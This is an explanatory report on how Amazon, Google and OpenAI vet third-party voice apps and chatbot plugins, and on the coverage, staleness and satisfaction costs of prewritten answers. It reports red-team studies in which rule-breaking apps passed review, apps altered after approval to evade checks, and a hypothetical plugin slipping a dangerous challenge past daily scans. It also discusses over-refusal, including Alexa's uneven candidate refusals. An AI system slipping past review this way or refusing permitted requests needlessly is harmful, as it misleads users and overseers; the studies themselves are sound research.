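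*Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (Lentzsch, Shah and colleagues, 2021) lists Amazon's main checks. Reviewers checked whether the app followed the content rules, whether its sample phrases made sense, whether it did what its description promised, and whether any required privacy policy link worked.

The extra rules for children and health mostly concerned personal data. Both companies strictly limited what children's apps could collect. Amazon required a parent's consent before a child could use such apps, but one consent covered all of them. It also restricted the collection of health information. A general rule against false information applied to medical facts, but a reviewer would often have needed medical training to enforce it.

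### An experiment with 615 rule-breaking apps

In *Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues (2020) tested the reviews by submitting apps that deliberately broke the rules. Between April 2019 and July 2020, they sent 234 apps to Amazon and 381 to Google. Most were simple apps that told a fact or a story. Each broke one of 55 rules, for example by carrying an advertisement, making a hateful remark or asking a child's name. The researchers removed the offending content once an app had passed, and usage records showed that no real users had encountered it.

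| | Submitted | Eventually approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general apps | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, children's apps | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general apps | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, children's apps | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Google therefore approved 148 of its 381 apps, or 39%. Amazon's figure includes 41 apps that it first rejected, then approved when the researchers resubmitted them. Nine of those rejections were about the user interface, so Amazon's reviewers initially caught a rule violation in at most 32 of the 234 apps, or about 14%.

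One cause was that reviewers usually listened to fewer than three replies. Even if an app's replies were independent, three clean replies would show only that its failure rate was probably below 63%. Amazon's reviewers also relied heavily on the developer's form, and an app was very likely to pass if its developer denied breaking any rule.

The decisions were also inconsistent. Amazon rejected an app about art twice, first under its ban on hateful material in any app, then under its ban on such material in children's apps. It approved the third submission, which still contained the offending remark. Some test apps announced aloud that they contained content that broke the rules, and Amazon approved those too.

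These results measure how often the reviews missed a bad app, not how many bad apps were in the stores. To look for bad apps already in the stores, Cheng and colleagues tested 755 of Alexa's 3,401 children's apps, choosing ones that had a privacy policy or poor ratings. They found 31 that broke the rules and 34 that did not work. Of the 31 that broke the rules, 18 seemed to collect personal data from children, nine promoted other products or websites, and four asked for good ratings. On Google's platform, one of 114 children's apps broke a rule.

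None of these violations was similar to the penny stunt. The children's section had not filled up with dangerous instructions despite Amazon's lax review, probably because very few developers want to hurt children. But a well-meaning developer can copy a dangerous challenge from a website, and a reviewer who hears two or three replies is unlikely to come across it. The researchers' search could also have missed such a challenge, because their software looked for words associated with personal data, violence and advertising.

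Users expected much more from the reviews. Cheng and colleagues surveyed 203 people online, about half of them Alexa users and half Google Assistant users. 71% of the Alexa users and 90% of the Google users said they "definitely" or "probably" trusted the company to detect inappropriate content. More than nine in ten in each group thought the company should reject bad apps before publishing them. Among the 67 parents of young children, only a third of the Alexa users and about half of the Google users thoroughly tested children's apps at least half the time before allowing them. A weak review may therefore do some harm, since parents who think a company has checked an app have less reason to check it themselves.

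### Whose app is answering?

Lentzsch and colleagues studied the store as a whole, collecting the public listings of 90,194 different Alexa apps from seven countries in January 2020. In the American store, 9,948 apps shared their spoken name with at least one other app, including 81 with the name "space facts". Since 2017 Alexa had been choosing among such apps automatically. It was much more likely to choose apps with more ratings, though this may be partly because the apps it chooses get more ratings.

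In effect, the router was choosing a supplier as well as an intent, and the user usually didn't know which one. All the apps spoke in Alexa's voice. Anupam Das, one of the researchers, said in an NC State announcement (2021) that people who play games or look for information on Alexa often think they are dealing only with Amazon.

Checking the developer's name would not necessarily have helped. The researchers published apps under names including Microsoft, Samsung and Ring, and Amazon objected only when they tried Philips. This was a weakness in the store, but they found no substantial malicious use of confusingly similar app names.

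The privacy checks also had gaps. Only 13.6% of children's apps in the American store linked to a privacy policy, compared with 42.2% of health and fitness apps. Amazon required a policy only for children's apps that used its official system for requesting personal data. Of 1,124 apps that used this system, about 23% did not fully disclose what data they could collect.

The most important finding for vetting was that Amazon did not review an app again when the developer changed the program behind it. Lentzsch and colleagues published a travel-planning app and then changed it to ask for the user's phone number, which it had not done during the review. Cheng and colleagues found the same gap at Google, where changing the sample phrases triggered a new review but changing the replies did not.

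### Approving content, a source or a system

Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On*, argue that this gap follows from how the platforms work. Because the program can run on the developer's server, reviewers never see it and can only talk to the app. Some phrases make sense only at a certain point in a conversation, so reviewers also have to work out how to reach that point. The company may not know when the developer changes the program.

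Reviewing a voice app is much harder when the reviewer can only speak to it. An editor could read a branching children's story with 364 passages in about six hours, but the reviewer would have to play it 243 times, once for each ending, which would take about 12 hours at three minutes each. The developer could then rewrite any passage the next day.

"Approved" can therefore mean three very different things.

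| What the company approves | What people have checked | What can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed content, such as a hundred written challenges | Every word the user will hear | Nothing, until someone approves a new version |
| A source, such as a hospital's website | The publisher and perhaps some of its pages | The pages, and which passages the software picks from them |
| A system, such as a voice app or a chatbot | A sample of its replies | Any reply |

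Amazon approved developers and listened to a few samples of what their apps said, but its store looked to users like a collection of approved content. Reviewers could learn something about a developer from the form, the description and the privacy policy, but very little about the responses they hadn't sampled.

Approving a system is still useful if the company tests it enough to estimate how often it fails. But that estimate can become worthless if the developer later changes the program without telling anyone.

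Seymour, Coté and Such propose that the platforms run the apps on their own servers, so they can detect changes and review the app again. Developers could also supply a map of every possible conversation, so testers could cover all of it. These changes would make voice apps more like phone apps, whose code the store holds. They would also slow updates and cost the platforms a lot at first. An app that fetches its text from elsewhere, such as a joke-of-the-day service, could still change without a new review, though the map would limit what the app could do with the new text.

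### What developers said, and Amazon's reply

Stricter review may also give developers more reason to avoid it. Seymour, Abdi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 developers for *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* and analysed 27 of the interviews. Many developers found certification arbitrary. One said that Amazon had rejected a feature after letting it through about 20 times, and another said that reviewers in different countries objected to different things. A review could take a day or two weeks. A booking app might fail because nothing was available to book when the reviewer tried it.

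Developers therefore preferred updates that did not need a new review, and some became reluctant to fix security flaws. If Amazon had made its reviews slower and more demanding without also checking changes to replies, it might have seen even less of what users heard.

Professional developers also believed that Amazon checked popular apps more strictly, which would be a sensible use of reviewers' time. Amazon has not published figures that would confirm this. If the developers were right, the test apps that Cheng and colleagues submitted probably got the lightest checks because they had almost no users, and the 100% approval rate overstates the risk to a typical user.

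Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added checks to its certification process. When Threatpost (2021) asked about the study by Lentzsch and colleagues, an Amazon spokesperson said that the company continually monitors live apps and that "any offending skills we identify are blocked during certification or quickly deactivated". That may be true, but it covers only the apps Amazon identifies, and the experiments were about apps it missed. Seymour, Coté and Such describe an app called "Praise Me", whose privacy-policy link led to a pornographic site and which was still asking users for personal data more than two years after researchers reported it.

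The approval rates date from 2020 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to Amazon's reviews today. Google has since dropped this kind of voice app and instead lets Assistant control ordinary phone apps.

### Do app stores inside chatbots have the same problem?

*LLM Platform Security* (2023) found that some add-ons in OpenAI's first store for ChatGPT, including one that asked users for money, seemed to break OpenAI's own rules. The next store, the GPT Store, offers versions of ChatGPT that users have customised with their own instructions and documents. OpenAI uses both software and people to review these before publication.

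Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested 782 of these customised chatbots, and 58.7% gave at least one reply that broke OpenAI's rules. The researchers chose chatbots for romance, cybersecurity and academic work, where violations were especially likely, so the sample was not random. A single bad reply counted as a failure, so the figure is a poor guide to how often users would see one. Some of the rules, such as the ban on romantic companions, reflect OpenAI's policy choices more than any immediate danger.

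The researchers compared the customised chatbots with the underlying GPT-4 and GPT-4o models and concluded that most violations originated in the models, and that customisation tended to amplify them. A reviewer could therefore have missed the main cause even after reading all of a developer's instructions.

OpenAI opened its current ChatGPT app directory to outside developers in December 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports that the directory grew from 122 apps that month to 888 by May 2026. OpenAI now calls the apps plugins, and its *Plugin guidelines* require them to suit users aged 13 to 17 and forbid them from targeting younger children or collecting protected health information. Developers must also verify their identity, which should make it much harder to pose as Samsung.

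According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the developer of an app that connects to their server submits a video for review, along with five requests that the app should handle and three that it should not. Reviewers may try other requests, but if they tried only these eight and saw no faults, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%. That figure also assumes that the requests are chosen at random, but the developer chooses them.

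After publication, OpenAI scans the developer's server every day. New functions stay unavailable until they pass, and if a scan flags a change to an existing function's description, ChatGPT keeps using the old description. This clearly improves on the Alexa reviews of 2020, because OpenAI looks for changes instead of relying on developers to report them. But the documented scans mainly check each function's description, not every answer it returns. Wang and colleagues point out that some apps assemble their messages to the model while running, so inspecting the code before publication cannot predict what they will send.

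Suppose an approved app has a function that returns an indoor challenge from a list. A week later, the developer could add the penny stunt to the list without changing the function's name or description, and the daily scan might find nothing wrong. ChatGPT could still stop it, because a language model normally reads the result before replying, and a current model would very probably recognise the danger. The old Alexa read out whatever the server sent. However, ChatGPT apps can also display their own panels, and the model may not be able to rewrite what appears there.

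Nobody seems to have published a test like Cheng and colleagues' for OpenAI's current directory, so outsiders do not know how many rule-breaking apps its reviewers would catch. A team that wants vetted jokes or challenges from an outside developer can avoid depending on such a review by asking for the text itself and having someone read each item before adding it to the team's own servers.

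## What does vetting cost in coverage, staleness and satisfaction?

A team that keeps every approved item on its own servers knows exactly what users can receive, but must write and update everything itself. It will never have an answer for every request, and some of its answers will go out of date. Users may also find the results dull or unhelpful.

### A few common requests and a long tail

People often ask for the same few things, but the rarer requests are so varied that together they make up a large share of the total. A common way to model this is Zipf's law, in which frequency falls in proportion to rank. The second most common request is half as common as the first, and the hundredth is one hundredth as common. If there are N distinct requests and a team answers the k most common, then

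coverage = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)

The table uses an invented feature that receives a million requests a day, with 100,000 distinct requests among them.

| Vetted answers | Coverage | Daily users of the least popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 827 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 83 |
| 10,000 | 81% | 8 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.8 |

Each tenfold increase in the collection adds about 19 percentage points of coverage. The share covered also depends on the number of distinct requests. With ten million, 1,000 answers would cover only 45%.

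Some narrow services come fairly close to this model, in which the top 1% of distinct queries make up 62% of requests. *Capacity Planning for Vertical Search Engines* (2010) found that 1% of distinct queries made up 41% of requests at one specialised search engine and 59% at another. Requests can be even more concentrated when the service leads the conversation. *Language Modelling For Task-Oriented Domains* describes an Italian telephone system for which seven forms of utterance covered 54% of a test set and 191 covered nearly 80%, though many of the common ones were probably short replies to the system's own questions.

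General web search is less concentrated. SparkToro's *New Research* (2024) analysed 332 million Google searches from about 130,000 American devices over 21 months. The 10,000 most popular search terms made up 46% of the total, whereas Zipf's law predicts about 74%. The true share is lower than 46%, because the data left out terms with fewer than 100 searches. Many of the most popular terms were names of websites, such as YouTube and Gmail, for which people want a link rather than an answer.

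SparkToro also obtained every search made in one month. Of roughly a million distinct terms, 59% appeared only once, but these made up just 2.2% of searches. So one-off requests are a smaller problem than their number suggests, at least in a group of this size. Most of the difficulty comes from moderately common requests, which matter too much to ignore but are so numerous that answering them takes a lot of work.

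A team should therefore measure coverage on a random sample of its own requests. Coverage measured on outside lists of popular questions will be too high, because the tools that compile these lists tend to miss rare searches, as *Estimating the Total Volume of Queries to a Search Engine* (2021) points out.

### When the answer exists but the software misses it

Coverage depends on what counts as the same request. "Can my dog have honey?" and "What's the word on my dog having honey?" need only one answer. If the 100,000 requests in the example had only 20,000 distinct meanings, with the same pattern of popularity, 1,000 answers would cover 71% instead of 62%. But the software has to recognise the paraphrases, and failures to do so can lose far more requests than gaps in the collection do.

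*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*, by researchers at Apple, reports how often answers prepared in advance could be served to later requests. The researchers prepared answers to the most common questions in the first fifth of two sets of requests, one from chat and one from search, covering 60% of that traffic. They stored one wording of each question. When they replayed the remaining requests with a strict similarity threshold, the software served a prepared answer to only 8.2% of chat requests and 2.2% of searches. The background checks they propose raised these shares to 19.4% and 8.6%.

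Part of the gap probably arose because later traffic contained questions that were rare or absent in the first fifth. The simulation also used a perfect judge, though in a separate check Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. A narrow feature with several stored wordings of each question should do much better. Still, a team that reports 60% coverage because its editors have answered 60% of past requests may greatly overestimate how many users benefit.

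*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* measured how many wrong answers a looser threshold produces on the same two sets of requests, this time with a cache that could reuse the answer to any earlier request.

| Similarity threshold | Chat requests given a stored answer | Chat requests given a wrong one | Searches given a stored answer | Searches given a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
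| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Human reviewers found mistakes in the labels that marked answers as right or wrong, so the true error rates are lower. But some answers are still wrong, and a customer who asks how to pause a subscription may be told how to cancel it.

A second model can check doubtful matches before the user gets an answer. An off-the-shelf checker helped with chat requests, but for searches it did worse than tightening the threshold. After training on examples from each set, the checker let the software serve up to 6.9 percentage points more chat requests and 2.3 points more searches at the same error rate. A perfect checker would have added 20 to 28 points.

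### Filling the gaps

Much of the record of requests that ended in a fallback may be noise, which can make it harder to use for finding missing answers. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) examined distinct utterances that a mobile voice assistant did not handle, and 70.6% came from accidental activations, often fragments of background speech. Another 24.1% were clear requests for something the assistant could do. These were mostly open-ended requests, such as general knowledge questions and creative writing, and less often structured tasks such as setting a timer. The analysis counted each utterance once, however often people said it, so it cannot show which gaps affected the most users.

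Once a team knows which answers are missing, a language model can draft them. This greatly reduces the work of writing, but people still have to check and approve each answer. In the example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 answers means checking another 9,000. At five minutes each, that takes 750 hours and raises coverage by 19 points. A feature with a million requests a day can easily justify that time, since 190,000 more people a day would get a vetted answer. A feature with a thousand requests a day would help only 190 more.

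Drafting doesn't help with personal requests, and every answer the team adds is another that can go out of date.

### How quickly a collection goes stale

Suppose items go out of date at a constant rate of λ a year and reviewers correct every stale item they find. An item that was right at its last review is still right after t years with probability e^(−λt). If T is the time between reviews, the average share of stale items is

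stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ (λT)

If items go out of date at a rate of 10% a year, about 4.8% are stale on average with annual reviews and about 1.2% with quarterly reviews. When λT (the rate times the review interval) is small, the stale share is roughly λT/2, so reviewing twice as often roughly halves the number of stale items and doubles the work. For a collection of 1,000 items, moving from annual to quarterly reviews reduces the average number of stale items from 48 to 12 and requires 3,000 more readings a year, or 100 hours at two minutes each.

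Whether that is worthwhile depends on the content. Outdated dosage information could poison someone, while an old joke may just mention a politician nobody remembers. The team can set a separate schedule for each kind of item.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads*, recommend this for stored answers generally. Their illustrative rates of change are 0.01% a day for programming patterns, 2% a day for technical documentation and 80% an hour for stock prices, news and weather. To keep the stale share below 1%, the formula would require a review about every 200 days for programming patterns, every day for documentation and every minute or so for prices, news and weather. Editors can't check facts every minute, so for that last group people should approve the source and the wording of the sentence, and software should fill in the current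 value.

The formula also assumes that items go out of date one at a time. But a single event can make many answers wrong at once, often on the day people are most interested in the subject.

### The candidate missing from Alexa's set answers

On 3 September 2024, a video spread on X of a woman asking Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa said it could not provide content that promoted a specific party or candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, Alexa called Harris "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments" and gave several reasons to support her. Trump's spokesman accused Amazon of interfering in the election.

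Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed* attributes its explanation to an unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff. Amazon had written set refusals for questions about Trump and Joe Biden, but had not added one for Harris after Biden withdrew on 21 July. Few people were asking about her. From then until 2 September, Alexa received 225 requests for reasons to vote for Harris, or about five a day, compared with 14,000 for Trump.

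The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024) reports, based on internal documents, that the answer about Harris was connected to Info LLM, software that Amazon had added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. At first, Alexa made fewer errors on political questions with it. This account fits with the earlier one, since a question with no set refusal would have gone through to the new software.

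The collection had gone out of date because it didn't include a new candidate in the election, although neither refusal had become false. Reviewing each existing item would not have revealed the problem, so someone had to check for missing items.

Writing answers to the most common requests first, as A.L.I.C.E.'s editor did, also fails here. Once Alexa refused to promote Trump, it needed to treat his opponent the same way, even though five requests a day would normally put a question about her far down the list. A team can approve answers in sets, so that nobody can publish a refusal about one candidate without covering the others.

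Set answers are quick to repair. According to Fox Business, Amazon learned of the problem within an hour of the video appearing and fixed it within two. But the Post reports that another widely viewed post showed Alexa giving reasons *not* to vote for Trump, so staff had to block that answer too. Amazon later audited the system and added set answers for all candidates and some other election questions. A router that detected any request to argue for or against a candidate would need less updating than a list of names, though it might also block factual questions, as Gemini did.

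Open routes can also be stale, so choosing retrieval over vetted content doesn't remove the need to check dates. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers when asked why to vote* reports that when reporters asked an Echo Show why they should vote for Trump, it cited the Associated Press as saying that the 2020 election would be on 3 November 2020. The Post also found that Alexa was still naming Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as a candidate after he had dropped out, an error unrelated to Info LLM.

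### Keeping answers current

Each vetted item needs a named person or team who must review it and can change it. Its record should also list its source, the date of its last review, the countries where it applies and an expiry date. If nobody reviews the item by then, the software can stop using it. Wang and colleagues' design works this way for stored answers, checking an answer's age before retrieving it.

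When vetted content expires, users get no answer instead of one that may be wrong. That is better for advice about a medicine but worse for a crisis message, which should not disappear because its owner was away and didn't renew it. For those few items, the software should alert a second person well before the expiry date and keep showing the message until someone replaces it.

Helpline numbers need particular care because even a well-written message doesn't help if nobody answers the phone. The eating-disorder charity that offered the chatbot Tessa was about to close its human helpline when the chatbot failed. A message containing that number could have passed every review before the closure and then sent someone in distress to a closed line. Software can check each day that the organisation's website still lists the number, and a person can ring it once a month.

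Adapting a thousand items for ten countries creates 10,000 items to review. An answer that tells people to call an ambulance needs a different phone number in Britain and America, and medicines have different names and rules. Teams can reduce the work by storing phone numbers and product names in a separate table, so that one correction updates every answer that uses them. The advice itself may still differ between countries, so a local expert has to read it.

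Some events should prompt an immediate review, such as a medicine recall, a change to the source page, a new candidate or a sudden rise in requests about one subject. The matching software also needs monitoring. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* found that training the checker made results worse on customer-support messages spanning several years, because the share of correct matches drifted over time. A simple statistical test could detect this drift, but someone would have to keep labelling new examples for it.

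### Do people dislike set answers, or getting no answer?

People who complain about a prewritten reply may dislike its wording, or they may be frustrated that it doesn't answer their question. Prewritten wording alone doesn't seem to bother people much if the reply is useful. In the Woebot trial, users were about as satisfied with prewritten replies as with generated ones.

Failing to answer is much more unpopular. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans an AI system's replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were split equally between correct and false answers. People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

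Participants liked correct answers best, then false answers, then refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate, so they were not fooled by all of them. Those who saw refusals rated answers nearly two points higher on average than refusals, even though half the answers were false.

The experiment also varied the wording of refusals. Some were a single sentence, while others added that the system had found too little information or conflicting information. When there were only two refusals, the explanation raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Explaining refusals therefore helps when they are rare, but satisfaction stayed below 2 even with an explanation.

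People also did not rate the refusing system's other answers as more accurate than those of a system that never refused, so a team can't count on users to see a missing answer as a sign of care.

These ratings probably understate the value of refusing, because the participants had not asked the questions themselves and nobody was harmed by acting on a false answer. Someone who took the wrong painkillers because of a false answer would presumably rate it lower afterwards. But a product team usually sees the immediate rating and not the later harm, so a team that optimises for ratings will tend to build an assistant that answers too often.

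### Better ways to say no

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of declining a request. Its 480 participants each rated eight replies, including full answers, flat refusals, refusals with a reason, suggestions of a related subject, and partial answers that gave general information without details someone could act on. Each participant imagined having either an innocent or a harmful reason for asking.

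People preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions. Partial answers were the next best, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Responses that gave a reason or suggested a related subject fell in between. The study covered only single exchanges about potentially harmful requests. It didn't measure how people would feel after a week of partial answers to ordinary questions.

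The partial answers were also deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was withheld. That would be a poor model for medical advice, because a user might think the answer was complete. A vetted feature can offer general information and make clear that the answer is incomplete. For an unlisted pair of painkillers, the fallback that refers the user to a pharmacist could also warn that some painkillers are dangerous together. The team needs only one such message for the whole intent. The warning is more useful than an apology, though the user still doesn't know whether the two medicines are safe together.

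Admitting the gap also avoids blaming the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons language models gave for refusing requests. About 70% of refusals appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, and only 1% cited the model's inability to help. Few included an apology or other softening language. A moral explanation may suit a refusal to help with a crime, but it would insult someone whose medicine isn't on the list.

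Repetition is a separate complaint and is easier to reduce. If software picks at random from 100 jokes, a user has a better than even chance of hearing a repeat within 13 requests. If it instead works through the whole list in a different order for each user, a child who asks for two jokes a day will hear no repeats for 50 days. After that, the team needs to add more jokes unless the child likes hearing the old ones again.

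### When users look elsewhere

An unanswered question doesn't go away. The user may ask a friend, search the web, try another chatbot or do without. Let f be the share who turn to another source, p_w the chance that it harms them, and p_n the chance of harm for those who do without. If the assistant's own open route has a chance p_o of a harmful answer, declining is safer only when

f × p_w + (1 − f) × p_n < p_o

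Suppose open generation would harm one person in a million. If a vetted assistant declines those requests instead, and 30% of the people it turns away go to a forum that harms one in 100,000, declining causes three injuries per million requests rather than one, even if everyone else comes to no harm. Those injuries don't appear in the assistant's record because they happen elsewhere.

The other source may also be as good or better, as people's usual sources were in the trial by Bean and colleagues. A team can influence where people go by linking to a good page or naming a service that is open at the time. It can also roughly estimate f by asking a sample of users a day later what they did. The hardest cases are people who ask late at night, because advice to see a pharmacist in the morning leaves them to decide alone whether to take the second painkiller now.
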